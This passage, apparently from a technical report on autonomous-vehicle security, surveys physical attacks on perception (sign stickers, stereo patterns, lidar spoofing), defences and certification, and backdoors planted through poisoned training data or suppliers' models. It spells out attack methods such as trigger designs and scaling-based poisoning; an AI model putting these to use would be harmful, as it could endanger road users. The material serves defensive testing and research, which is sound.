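The fraction d/(vt) is the number of storage moments in the approach, and each segment gets an equal share of them.

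When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the rebuilt RP2 attack hid a stop sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average. It succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The car would therefore usually recognise the sign before reaching it, and the attack's system-level success rate was 6.6 per cent. SIB hid the sign in 87.1 per cent of frames on average, and its system-level success rate was 45.1 per cent. SIB's false-sign attack had a system-level success rate of 87.6 per cent, which fell to 64.2 per cent when the team transferred the attack to other models.

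The production-car tests did not include false signs, so the reassuring 6.67 per cent applies only to hiding.

These metrics make the simplifying assumption that the moments are independent. Successive frames show the same sticker to the same model in similar light, so failures tend to occur together. If they always coincided, the hiding attack in the ten-moment example would succeed 90 per cent of the time instead of 35. The result also depends heavily on t. For a car at 30 mph with a detection distance of 30 metres and a constant 90 per cent success rate, SysHA is about 79 per cent if storing a sign takes one second and below 1 per cent if it takes a twentieth of a second. The experiments showed only that one second was enough, so the researchers averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second.

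The same formula suggests that the slow approach on the roof made hiding harder. With a one-second storage time, cutting the speed from 30 to 5 mph lowers SysHA from 79 to 24 per cent because the car has more time to detect the object. Memory also cannot explain all the results, since Car 1 resisted all six attacks without it and the only car that failed had it. Wang and colleagues themselves call memory one potential major factor.

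### Stereo cameras and tape on the lens

A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If the lenses are B metres apart, the focal length is F pixels and the point shifts by s pixels between the images, its distance in metres is F · B / s. The matching point is hard to find on a surface with a repeating pattern. With lenses 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the back of a car 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, which would put the car at 15 or 7.5 metres.

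A team led by Sara Rampazzi deceived a perception system by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The system placed part of the vehicle close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, when it was actually farther away. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested it in simulation and with a real vehicle. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The university's account gives no success rates, speeds or distances, so it is unclear how often the attack works.

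Repeating a pattern is not always enough to cause a large error in measured distance. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern was measured at 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away, and the researchers had to design the pattern's spacing to get a large error. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered whole objects with a computed texture and ran system-level tests on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform. The texture had little effect unless it was consistent between the left and right views, which an attack on a single camera does not require.

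An attacker can also target the camera. *DoubleStar* (2021) used light to create false obstacles in two commercial stereo cameras and a drone, from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies physical imperfections on the camera side, such as scratches, for which an attacker needs no light source.

Researchers from Munich presented a related method, the perspective-shift attack, at the VehicleSec 2026 conference. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes how the attacker puts a particular tape over a lidar or camera. Laskov's summary contains no measurements. The attacker must touch the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside. Unlike a doctored sign, the tape travels with the car, so it could affect that car at every junction until someone notices it.

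### Lidar at driving speed

A lidar measures how long its laser pulses take to return. An attacker can send their own pulses to make it detect objects that aren't there or to mask the returns from real ones. Until recently, nobody had done this to a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h, and most experiments used a stationary sensor a few metres away.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a 2025 conference paper by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a device they built that finds a lidar by its infrared light and follows it with a motorised mount. They placed the device beside a private road, with a pedestrian 10 metres from it, and drove a lidar-equipped car towards them at up to 60 km/h. The device could aim at the car from 110 metres away.

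At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from one recent lidar in every frame between 30 and 70 metres and in 96 per cent of frames between 20 and 30 metres. The researchers give the braking distance at that speed as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. If the driving software needs half a second to respond, the car travels another 8 metres, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 28 metres could already be too close to stop in time.

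Some newer lidars recognise their own pulses by the interval between them. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack for these sensors and report complete success beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h. Between 20 and 30 metres the rate fell to 50 per cent. That rate is only meaningful when compared with how often the detector fails without an attack. At that range, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of cases when it wasn't under attack, so it isn't clear that the attack added anything.

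The researchers also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car. It also stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there as long as the attack continued. For safety, the researchers ran the collision test at 5 km/h and the false-wall test at 15 km/h. The high-speed measurements and the collision come from separate experiments with different lidars, and nobody has yet shown both in one experiment. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) continue the work in *From Lab to Road* by studying how to detect such attacks.

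Whether a hidden object leads to a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. According to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey that traces errors from sensor to collision, this attack requires the lidar to dominate when the vehicle combines its sensor data, and the attacker to keep the object hidden continuously until the vehicle is close. The Autoware test met the first condition because the system detected obstacles with lidar alone.

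Lidar spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common positioning algorithms on real ground vehicles. Streets with many distinctive features used to offer some protection, but *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success there with false points that change over time.

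### A test plan

A plan for testing whether a car might read a 30 sign as 80 should first state what access the attacker has. A realistic outsider can buy the same car and watch its display while trying different signs, but doesn't have the model's weights. The manufacturer has the weights and should use them in testing, because attacks computed on the actual model are a harder test than attacks computed on another model, which may fail only because they don't transfer.

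The test can then move from cheap experiments to expensive ones.

| Stage | What the team does | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Computes patterns and adds them to recorded images at many distances, angles and light levels | Share of frames misread, by distance | Effects of printing, the lens and motion |
| Simulation | Runs the whole driving software past the most damaging patterns | Share of approaches on which the controller accepts 80 | Differences between simulated and real images |
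| Track | Prints the patterns and drives the production camera past them at road speeds | The same share, in real light | Rare failures and untested weather |
| Whole vehicle | Repeats the worst cases with the map, memory, other sensors and speed control active | How much the car speeds up, and for how long | Other roads and later software versions |

The team should not choose patterns by their average success alone. A false reading of 80 in only a few frames looks harmless in the digital test, but it may be enough to fool a car that remembers the signs it has read. The team should also test an unaltered sign and a sign with a random pattern at every stage. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of the attack from ordinary errors or from the effect of covering part of the sign.

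Testers need to choose the test conditions as carefully as the attack patterns. Tests on sunny afternoons would probably not reveal the attack in *Beyond the Glow*, which used luminescent lane markers. In digital tests, these markers made lane-detection models fail in anywhere from about a third of cases to all of them, and physical tests on a device running the driver-assistance software Openpilot confirmed the risk. Tests of depth or distance perception also need an independent measurement for comparison. The real-vehicle experiment in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) collected about 144 image pairs per test, but the vehicle carried no lidar, so the researchers had to estimate the correct depths from images.

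Testing one sensor at a time can miss a coordinated attack. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, includes a simulated attack that combines infrared light with lidar spoofing so that false signals in two sensors support each other.

Finally, the team must fix the pass criterion and the number of runs before testing starts. If an attack fails in all of n independent runs, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 63 per cent for three runs and just under 10 per cent for 30. To rule out a pattern that fools one car in fifty, the team needs 149 approaches without a success. That is practical in simulation but slow on a track, where the light changes during the day. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours for each car.

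### Bounded error as a pass criterion

Wallace Ruiz proposes a requirement for SESIP, a scheme for certifying the security of components in connected devices. It limits the prediction error to at most e for every δ within the boundary ε. Its advantage is that two laboratories can argue about the same number. But the proposal leaves the pattern, the boundary and the permitted error to be set for each product, and the strength of a certificate depends almost entirely on those choices.

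To cover black tape, a test of the speed-limit reader needs to define the permitted alterations by area, such as any colour on up to a tenth of the sign, and include a range of distances, viewing angles and light. If the test allows the model to misread 5 per cent of frames and the car has ten independent chances to store a sign, the car would store a false limit on about 40 per cent of approaches. The component would pass, but the car would still have a serious problem. A better criterion would cap the share of approaches on which the car accepts a wrong speed limit, although that means testing more than the component.

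Testing also cannot show that a property holds "for every δ". A laboratory may try a thousand patterns without success, and an attacker may still find one that works. The random changes that the proposal allows at SESIP level 2 would be a particularly weak test, as the segmentation results show. The formal arguments at levels 4 and 5 could in principle cover every change within the boundary, but not changes outside it.

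Wallace Ruiz acknowledges that evaluators still lack an agreed catalogue of attack methods for AI, as well as specific requirements for adversarial testing and retraining. Without the catalogue, two laboratories could award the same level after trying very different attacks. Retraining is also a problem because it changes the weights, and the certificate covers only the configuration the laboratory evaluated. After an update, the manufacturer should rerun the old attack patterns and compute new ones for the new model, because the old patterns alone would mostly show whether attacks transfer from the previous version.

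## Making perception harder to deceive

When tests show that a pattern can deceive a model, the developer can change the model, the image it receives, or the evidence the car needs before it acts on a reading. Each change reduces accuracy, adds computing time or does both, and none protects against every attack.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training process. At every step, the algorithm attacks the model in its current state, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, write this as a min-max problem:

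minimise over w: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

The formula is meant to produce a model that resists every change δ within the limit ε. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers run a fast attack for a few steps and train on whatever it finds. A slower or differently designed attack may find a change that never came up in training. The formula also leaves out changes beyond the limit, so training a model on faint changes to every pixel won't necessarily make it resist a bold sticker.

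Halmosi and colleagues showed that testing with weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, ran ten attacks on each image and kept the most damaging result. Models trained on half attacked and half ordinary images had looked robust in earlier papers, but in this test they labelled at most 0.04 per cent of pixels correctly. The best model trained only on attacked images got 70 per cent right under attack. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 83 per cent, compared with 93 for a normal model, and its average overlap with the true areas of each class fell from 66 to 31 per cent. Road and sky fill most of a street scene, so a model can label most pixels correctly while missing small objects such as signs.

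Training a detector on adversarial patches can likewise leave it vulnerable to other patches. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a detector on stop signs with adversarial patches. This cut one attack's success rate on stop signs from 72.8 to 19.0 per cent, counting an attack as successful if the detector missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the sign. But a patch designed to hide people still succeeded against the same detector in 67.6 per cent of images, down from 68.5. The training slightly lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary images, from 0.562 to 0.539, and added no delay in the car.

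The network's design also affects how far a patch's influence spreads. Many newer vision models use attention, which lets each part of an image influence how the model interprets the others. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues put a patch in one corner of an image and tried to impose a false labelling on the whole scene. The overlap between the model's output and the false labelling was 6 per cent in a network without attention and 75 per cent in one with image-wide attention. In networks with image-wide attention, capping the influence of any single position cut the overlap by up to about 20 percentage points on average.

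### Finding and removing patches

Other defences inspect the image before the model processes it. Some smooth out areas with unusually sharp texture. Others use a second network trained to find patches, or a generative model that flags whatever doesn't look like a normal image. The software then blanks out or repairs the suspicious area.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences using 94,000 images. It measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. With patches and no defence, 11 detectors averaged 31 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised this to 77 and took about 70 milliseconds per image. Another defence, PAD, reached 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 400 metres.

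Removing part of an image can also cause the detection failures it is meant to prevent. In tests with printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

Natural-looking patches get past many of these checks. Detectors scored 73 against one such patch both with and without the defence SAC. That patch was a weaker attack than a conventional one, against which undefended detectors scored only 34. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a pattern for hiding pedestrians from roadside cameras. NAPGuard, the most accurate patch finder in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, detected it in only 1 of 525 real images. More varied training data helps. Retraining SAC on the larger collection of patches raised its score against a type it had not been trained on from 4 to 71.

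An attacker can also evade a check by removing the feature it relies on. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LGS, which smooths sharp textures, lowered the success rate of an ordinary stop-sign patch from 72.8 to 52.1 per cent, but raised that of a smooth patch from 37.5 to 41.4 per cent. The smooth patch was still less effective than the ordinary one, with or without LGS.

### Certificates for small changes and for patches

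A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given image. The proof holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only within that limit.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and returns the class that the model chooses most often. A small change to the original shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a small share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins with a probability of at least p, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

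R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values. Changing each by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 · √7,500, or about 43, which is roughly 75 times the certified radius. A perturbation within the radius, spread evenly over the patch, would change each value by less than 0.007, which nobody would notice. Certifying the whole patch with the same p would require noise with a standard deviation of almost 19, which would completely obscure the sign.

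Randomised smoothing is also slow. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.99, the model must give the same answer for almost 700 noisy copies of an image. The method works much better against faint changes across an image than against stickers.

Certificates made for patches assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image but can use any colours inside it. The unreviewed preprint *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, PatchCleanser, on German traffic signs. It assumes one square patch of 20 by 20 pixels on an image of 128 by 128, which is 2.4 per cent of the area. PatchCleanser covers the image with 36 overlapping square masks, large enough that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

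To certify a clean image, the developer tests the model on it with every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the model identifies the sign correctly each time, no permitted patch can change the final answer. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to that sign. The mask that hides the patch leaves only genuine parts of the image, so the model answers correctly, and it still does when a second mask is added. If another mask leads to a wrong answer, adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. PatchCleanser overrules the majority only for an answer that stays the same under every second mask, so it never overrules the majority for a wrong answer.

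Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8 per cent of the images with a normally trained model, because a mask over the centre of a sign often hides its symbol. None of 651 speed-limit images qualified in a smaller network with normal training, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same without their digits. Training on masked signs raised the larger model's certified share to 60.0 per cent. Accuracy on clean images with the defence running fell from 96.1 to 93.7 per cent.

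The guarantee covers only one small patch. If a 75-centimetre sign fills the image, the patch can be about 12 centimetres wide, which excludes a longer strip of tape. Two separate stickers are also excluded. PatchCleanser runs the model 36 times if the output is the same for all the single masks, and up to 666 times if it isn't. At 5 milliseconds per run, one after another, that takes 0.18 seconds in the first case and up to 3.3 seconds in the second.

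Finding objects in a whole scene is harder still. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, took almost 97 times as long as the detector alone. It lowered the ordinary stop-sign patch's success rate only from 72.8 to 65.1 per cent.

### Agreement between sensors

Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures shape and distance, and radar works better in bad weather and darkness. A sticker that deceives the camera barely changes what the lidar measures. If at least one sensor is unaffected, the car can use its data to reject a false result, but the software that combines the sensors' data, known as sensor fusion, must still use it correctly.

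How well multiple sensors protect a car depends much on the rule it follows when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can deceive the camera 80 per cent of the time and the lidar 10 per cent, independently. If the car reacts to an object that either sensor reports, the attacker can hide an obstacle 8 per cent of the time but invent one 82 per cent of the time. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the two figures swap. A designer who wants fewer missed pedestrians must therefore accept more false braking.

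Many systems don't have such a simple rule. Some combine finished detections, while others merge intermediate data from all the sensors in a neural network, where a corrupted camera signal can outweigh an accurate lidar signal. The 2023 study *Fusion is Not Enough* tested five such camera-lidar models, and a patch aimed only at the camera cut detection accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353.

A single object can also deceive several sensors. Using full knowledge of the fusion software, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, reshaped ordinary objects such as a traffic cone so that both the camera and the lidar missed them. The attack succeeded in more than 90 per cent of digital tests on recorded road scenes. In a miniature set-up, both sensors missed a printed object 85 to 90 per cent of the time. In simulation, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered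 cone in all 100 runs but never hit a normal one.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended this to radar. Two small objects that combined a colour pattern with a reflective surface continuously hid a car from the camera, lidar and radar on a real test vehicle. The team again had full knowledge of the system, and the objects had to be in precisely chosen positions.

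False signals from separate sensors can also support each other. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false camera and lidar data to 400 recorded scenes, and the perception system accepted the false car or pedestrian in 342 of them (85.5 per cent). They inserted the data digitally, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could produce both signals on a road. A physical attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car and synchronise them to within tens of milliseconds.

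Additional sensors make many attacks harder, particularly those that use stickers. But if one object can affect all the sensors, their failures are not independent, so a developer can't calculate the chance that they all fail by multiplying their separate probabilities of failure.

### Consistency over time and with the map

A car sees the same sign in many frames and can compare them. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) uses a majority vote over several frames to decide whether an object carries an attack. Voting can also protect sign reading, but it works well only against weak attacks. Suppose a sticker makes the camera misread a speed limit as 80 in 30 per cent of frames, with each frame independent of the others. Over nine frames, a car that accepts a single reading of 80 would adopt the false limit on 96 per cent of approaches, while a car that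 requires a majority would do so on about 10 per cent. If the sticker works in 60 per cent of frames, the car that requires a majority would adopt the false limit on 73 per cent of approaches.

Software can also check for sudden disappearances. A patch tends to make an object vanish at once, whereas an object that moves away shrinks gradually. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares each frame's detections with those in an earlier frame and runs the slower stage of its defense only if they differ too much.

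AdROD has a similar mode. When a tracked object abruptly disappears for three frames, the system activates up to ten extra detectors. It generates their weights from new random numbers for every frame, so an attacker can't know which detectors will process a patch. The tracking adds 3 per cent to the processing time when nothing is wrong, and processing takes about five times as long on average during an attack. Running all ten detectors continuously would take 13 times as long, reducing the speed to 5.4 frames a second on the researchers' hardware.

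On a private road, a printed patch hid a stop sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With the on-demand defence, the attack succeeded in an average of 5.8 per cent of frames over the whole approach. The defence did less well in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where it cut one patch's success only from 75.9 to 34.5 per cent. It also can't help if the patch hides the sign from the first frame, because the system never starts tracking the sign.

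Attacks that cause no sudden change are harder to notice. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) slightly shifted the detected positions of vehicles so that the car would mispredict their movement. PercepGuard, a check for consistency over time, flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on drones that follow a target, optimises its pattern to look consistent in both space and time.

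A stored map is independent of the camera, so a sticker on a sign can't change it. But it may be out of date or lack a temporary speed limit at roadworks, and a car with a false position may look up the wrong road. The map is therefore most useful for deciding which camera readings need more evidence.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these success rates come from patterns computed against the undefended model. An attacker who buys the car can study its defences too.

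Zheng and colleagues redesigned their attacks for each defence and found that many defences, including SAC, failed. PAD resisted the attacks better because its large segmentation model is hard to optimise against, and DIFFender benefited from its randomness. Zmask and Jedi detect properties that effective patches tend to have, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch.

Wu and colleagues tested the version of AdROD that runs all ten detectors continuously, giving the attacker increasing knowledge of it. The attacker never knew the random numbers used in the car. In all but the first row of the table, the attacker computed the patch against two simulated detectors as well as the original one.

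| What the attacker knows | Success without the defence | Success with AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| The original detector | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also some previously generated detectors | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| The original detector and the generator | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| All of these | 62.8% | 24.5% |

Knowing the defence raised attackers' success rate from 19.5 to at most 25.7 per cent. The attacker who knew everything did slightly worse than one who knew less. Attackers who simulated ten detectors instead of two did worse still, succeeding 15 to 18 per cent of the time against AdROD and 22 to 33 per cent against the undefended detector. More knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the search probably didn't find it. The 25.7 per cent is therefore better read as a lower bound on a well-informed attacker's success rate.

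Patch certificates avoid this problem within their limits. Saxena and colleagues measured 85.7 per cent accuracy against patches computed for the undefended model, and their certificate covers 60.0 per cent of images. Accuracy against the most effective permitted patch must lie between these two figures.

### Measures for reading speed limits

The most valuable measure for the speed-limit reader is the map rule from the risk assessment, which stops a sign alone from raising the car's speed. It works against black tape, printed patches and projected signs because the car doesn't have to recognise the attack. When the camera reads a lower limit than the one on the map, the car should slow down gently, since the sign may be genuine or an attempt to make the car brake.

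The car should also require a majority of frames to agree before it stores a speed limit, since a single false reading could otherwise stay in its memory until it passes the sign. Nine frames at ten per second take 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres. This delay is acceptable for a change of speed limit, but not for detecting a pedestrian.

Adversarial training makes sense here because the developer knows which objects to protect and the method adds no delay in the car. The training images should include tape and stickers as well as computed patterns. The developer should check the results separately for small, distant signs, because the overall average could hide a loss of accuracy on them.

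On roads with no speed limit in the map, the car could accept a higher limit only if the model reads the same number under all 36 masks. Wherever an attacker places a single patch of the permitted size, one of the masks hides it, so a 30 sign could pass as an 80 only if the model misreads a clean 30, partly covered by the mask, as 80. The developer can measure how often that happens. Many genuine signs will fail the check when a mask hides their digits, but the car then keeps its lower limit. The model should be able to answer "unreadable" in such cases, whereas Saxena and colleagues' training teaches it to name a sign every time.

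Lidar can confirm that there is a physical plate where the camera detects a sign, which would help to reject an image of a sign projected onto a wall. It can't reliably read the number on the plate, so it offers little protection against a doctored sign.

Automatic patch removal is a poor choice for this function because it could erase a digit. A patch finder could still run in the background, where a delay of several seconds would do no harm, and save images of suspicious signs for engineers to examine.

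## Protecting training data and suppliers' models

When a car saves images of suspicious signs for engineers to examine, an attacker who planted those signs may get the images into the next training set. Many other people can also change what a driving model learns, most of them without going near a car.

### From the road to the release

The table follows one image of a 30 sign from the camera to a finished model.

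| Step | What happens to the image | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A test car or a customer's car stores it with the time and position | Anyone who can place an object in view, or who has access to the car's computer |
| Upload | The car sends it to the manufacturer | Someone who controls a car, or its login details, and sends invented footage |
| Selection | Software and engineers pick the footage worth labelling | An engineer who edits the rules, or an outsider who stages scenes that the rules favour |
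| Labelling | A contractor's worker draws a box around the sign and enters "30" | The worker, a reviewer or an intruder in the contractor's systems |
| Storage | It waits on a server with the rest of the dataset | Administrators, or anyone with a stolen password |
| Training | Scripts shrink the image and use it to adjust the weights | Engineers with write access, and the makers of the software libraries |
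| Release | Engineers test, compress and sign the model | Anyone who can swap the file before the signature |

A railway's maintenance records go through similar steps. After release, the model needs separate protection in the vehicle.

Labelling is a weak point because manufacturers often buy it as a service. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a malicious data vendor or annotation company could easily poison a dataset.

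Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on the car's hardware. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite research in which this compression activated malicious behaviour. Tests on the original model would miss that behaviour, so the developer has to repeat them on the compressed version.

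Some training material does not come from the manufacturer's own cars. Developers use public datasets because collecting and labelling footage is expensive. They also adapt pretrained models, often without seeing the data used to train them. Software that generates synthetic images can label them automatically because it records where it places each object. However, these labels may go unchecked, and a corrupted generator could repeat the same error in thousands of images.

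### Why a poisoned model passes its tests

The first published backdoor experiments, in *BadNets* (2017), also covered traffic signs. The trigger was a mark the size of a sticky note (a yellow square, or a picture of a bomb or a flower). Each of the three poisoned models classified more than 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

If poisoned examples make up a share p of the training set, training minimises

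(1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_trigger,

where the two losses are the average errors on clean and poisoned examples. The two goals hardly conflict, because the trigger shows the model which answer to give. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the *BadNets* researchers found filters that had learned to recognise the trigger, while the rest of the network behaved as before.

An ordinary accuracy test measures

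A = (1 − q) · A_clean + q · A_trigger,

where q is the share of test images that contain the trigger. If that is one image in 100,000, even a backdoor that works every time lowers the measured accuracy by no more than 0.001 percentage points. A developer would never notice.

### Traffic cones and mud

Han and colleagues used two traffic cones as a trigger, one upright and one lying beside it, at a fixed position near the lane boundary. They had found no such arrangement in common driving datasets. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public lane-detection dataset, and redrew the lane so that it led the wrong way.

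They then trained four types of lane detector and measured the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel. On 50 images with the cones, the unpoisoned models were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. Twenty poisoned images, or 0.55 per cent of the training set, raised the error to between 15.8 and 24.6 degrees, and using 100 made little further difference. On clean images, the poisoned models' error stayed below 3 degrees.

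A careful reviewer would spot a lane drawn the wrong way, so the team also built a version with labels that look correct. It exploits the way software shrinks each image before training. The full-size image shows an ordinary bend with a matching label. The shrunken image shows a different road that bends the other way, with the cones beside it, so the label is wrong. This version caused errors of 21 to 35 degrees. The attacker has to know the shrinking method, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors the team examined used one of the same two methods.

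The researchers also tried the attack on a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned vehicle, which mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit roadside trees. They present these runs as demonstrations and report no success rate.

A trigger with a fixed shape and position is fragile. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar cone attack by measuring the share of lane points that the model placed where the attacker wanted them. Moving the cones cut the score on one detector from 94 to 55 per cent. Attacks that appear to have no effect still score about 53 per cent, so the moved cones did almost nothing.

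Their own trigger was an irregular patch of brown pixels, so that mud of almost any shape could activate the backdoor. Across changes in position, shape, light and weather, the four detectors averaged 83 to 95 per cent when 10 per cent of the training images contained the patch, and 67 to 88 per cent when 1 per cent did. The weakest of these results is much less impressive when compared with the 53 per cent.

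The team then ran a small robot car 180 times along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h, with a backdoored model steering it. The car left its lane in 5 to 10 per cent of runs on a clean track, 90 to 95 per cent with a mud sticker on the track, and 75 to 85 per cent with a slightly dirty lens. This is good evidence that a backdoor can steer a vehicle, but it doesn't show that the attack would work at road speed or against a car's other safeguards. Using mud as the trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because real mud could activate the backdoor at any time, including during the manufacturer's dirty-lens tests.

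Triggers are also becoming harder to see. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add natural-looking objects where a lane detector is most sensitive. They report an average gain of 10.87 per cent in attack success over earlier methods. They assume an attacker who has the whole training set and knows which model the victim will use, which is more than most labelling workers would know.

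### Triggers that unfold over time

Some poisoned training data cannot be detected by looking at any single frame. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on an open video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving scene. In 5 per cent of about 28,000 training sequences, the researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider into the first four frames and left the next four unaltered. The model learned to predict that this rider would disappear.

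A second model, which the researchers trained only on clean data, used these predictions to plan the car's path. When a rider appeared in all four starting frames, the world model predicted a future without the rider in 92.5 per cent of cases, and the planner drove on when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3 per cent. Both errors occurred in 86.2 per cent of cases. The tests used recorded video rather than a car on a road, but they show that a planner trained on clean data can inherit a backdoor from a supplier's model.

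An auditor who checked individual frames would find a plausible rider in some, an authentic street in others, and no false labels. The auditor would have to play the whole sequence to see the rider vanish. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) goes further, using coordinated movements by several other vehicles as the trigger. So far, that attack exists only in simulation.

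### VillainNet

A SuperNet is a network that contains up to about 10¹⁹ smaller networks, which share its weights. A car could switch between them as conditions change, for example to a slower but more accurate one in a storm. Training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so organisations often share pretrained ones.

Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that works in only one chosen subnetwork. They presented the paper, *VillainNet*, at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. Ordinary poisoning had affected nearly all the subnetworks, so testing any one of them would have revealed it. The team therefore changed the training process to suppress the backdoor more strongly in subnetworks that differed more from the target. This attack requires control of the training, not just poisoned images. A malicious supplier, an insider or someone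 who has infected the training servers could have that control.

The team put a coloured square on 10 per cent of the training images. On German traffic signs, the backdoor's success rate was 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, depending on the target subnetwork, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 94 to 96 per cent. Georgia Tech reports a success rate of 99 per cent, near the top of that range, in *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. Oygenblik reports in *VillainNet presented at CCS 25* that the conference's reviewers gave the work a "Results Reproducible" badge.

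The estimate that detection takes 66 times the computing effort comes from a test in which the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks for each of 12 versions of the attack. The backdoor was detectable in an average of 33 subnetworks per version, and in only 4 for the best-hidden version. From these counts, the researchers calculated that a tester would have to check an average of 66 subnetworks to find an affected one, or 250 in the hardest case.

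If one subnetwork in 66 reveals the backdoor, checking 66 at random has a chance of just over 63 per cent of finding one that does, and a 95 per cent chance takes 197 checks. The researchers also identified the affected subnetworks by showing them the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't know.

Georgia Tech's announcement describes attackers who take control of a taxi and hold its passengers hostage. The experiments tested only image classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects, not a vehicle. The announcement also calls the search for the backdoor infeasible, which seems too pessimistic for a sign reader, since even 200 checks of a small model may be practical. A manufacturer could also restrict the car to a fixed list of subnetworks, such as six, and check each one.

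### Incidents in the AI supply chain

The documented incidents are much more ordinary. Smith and Ingram describe how attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software in late 2022. It had the same name as a component of a preview version of PyTorch, a framework for training neural networks, and the standard installer gave the public copy priority. The package collected user names, IP addresses and files from developers' computers.

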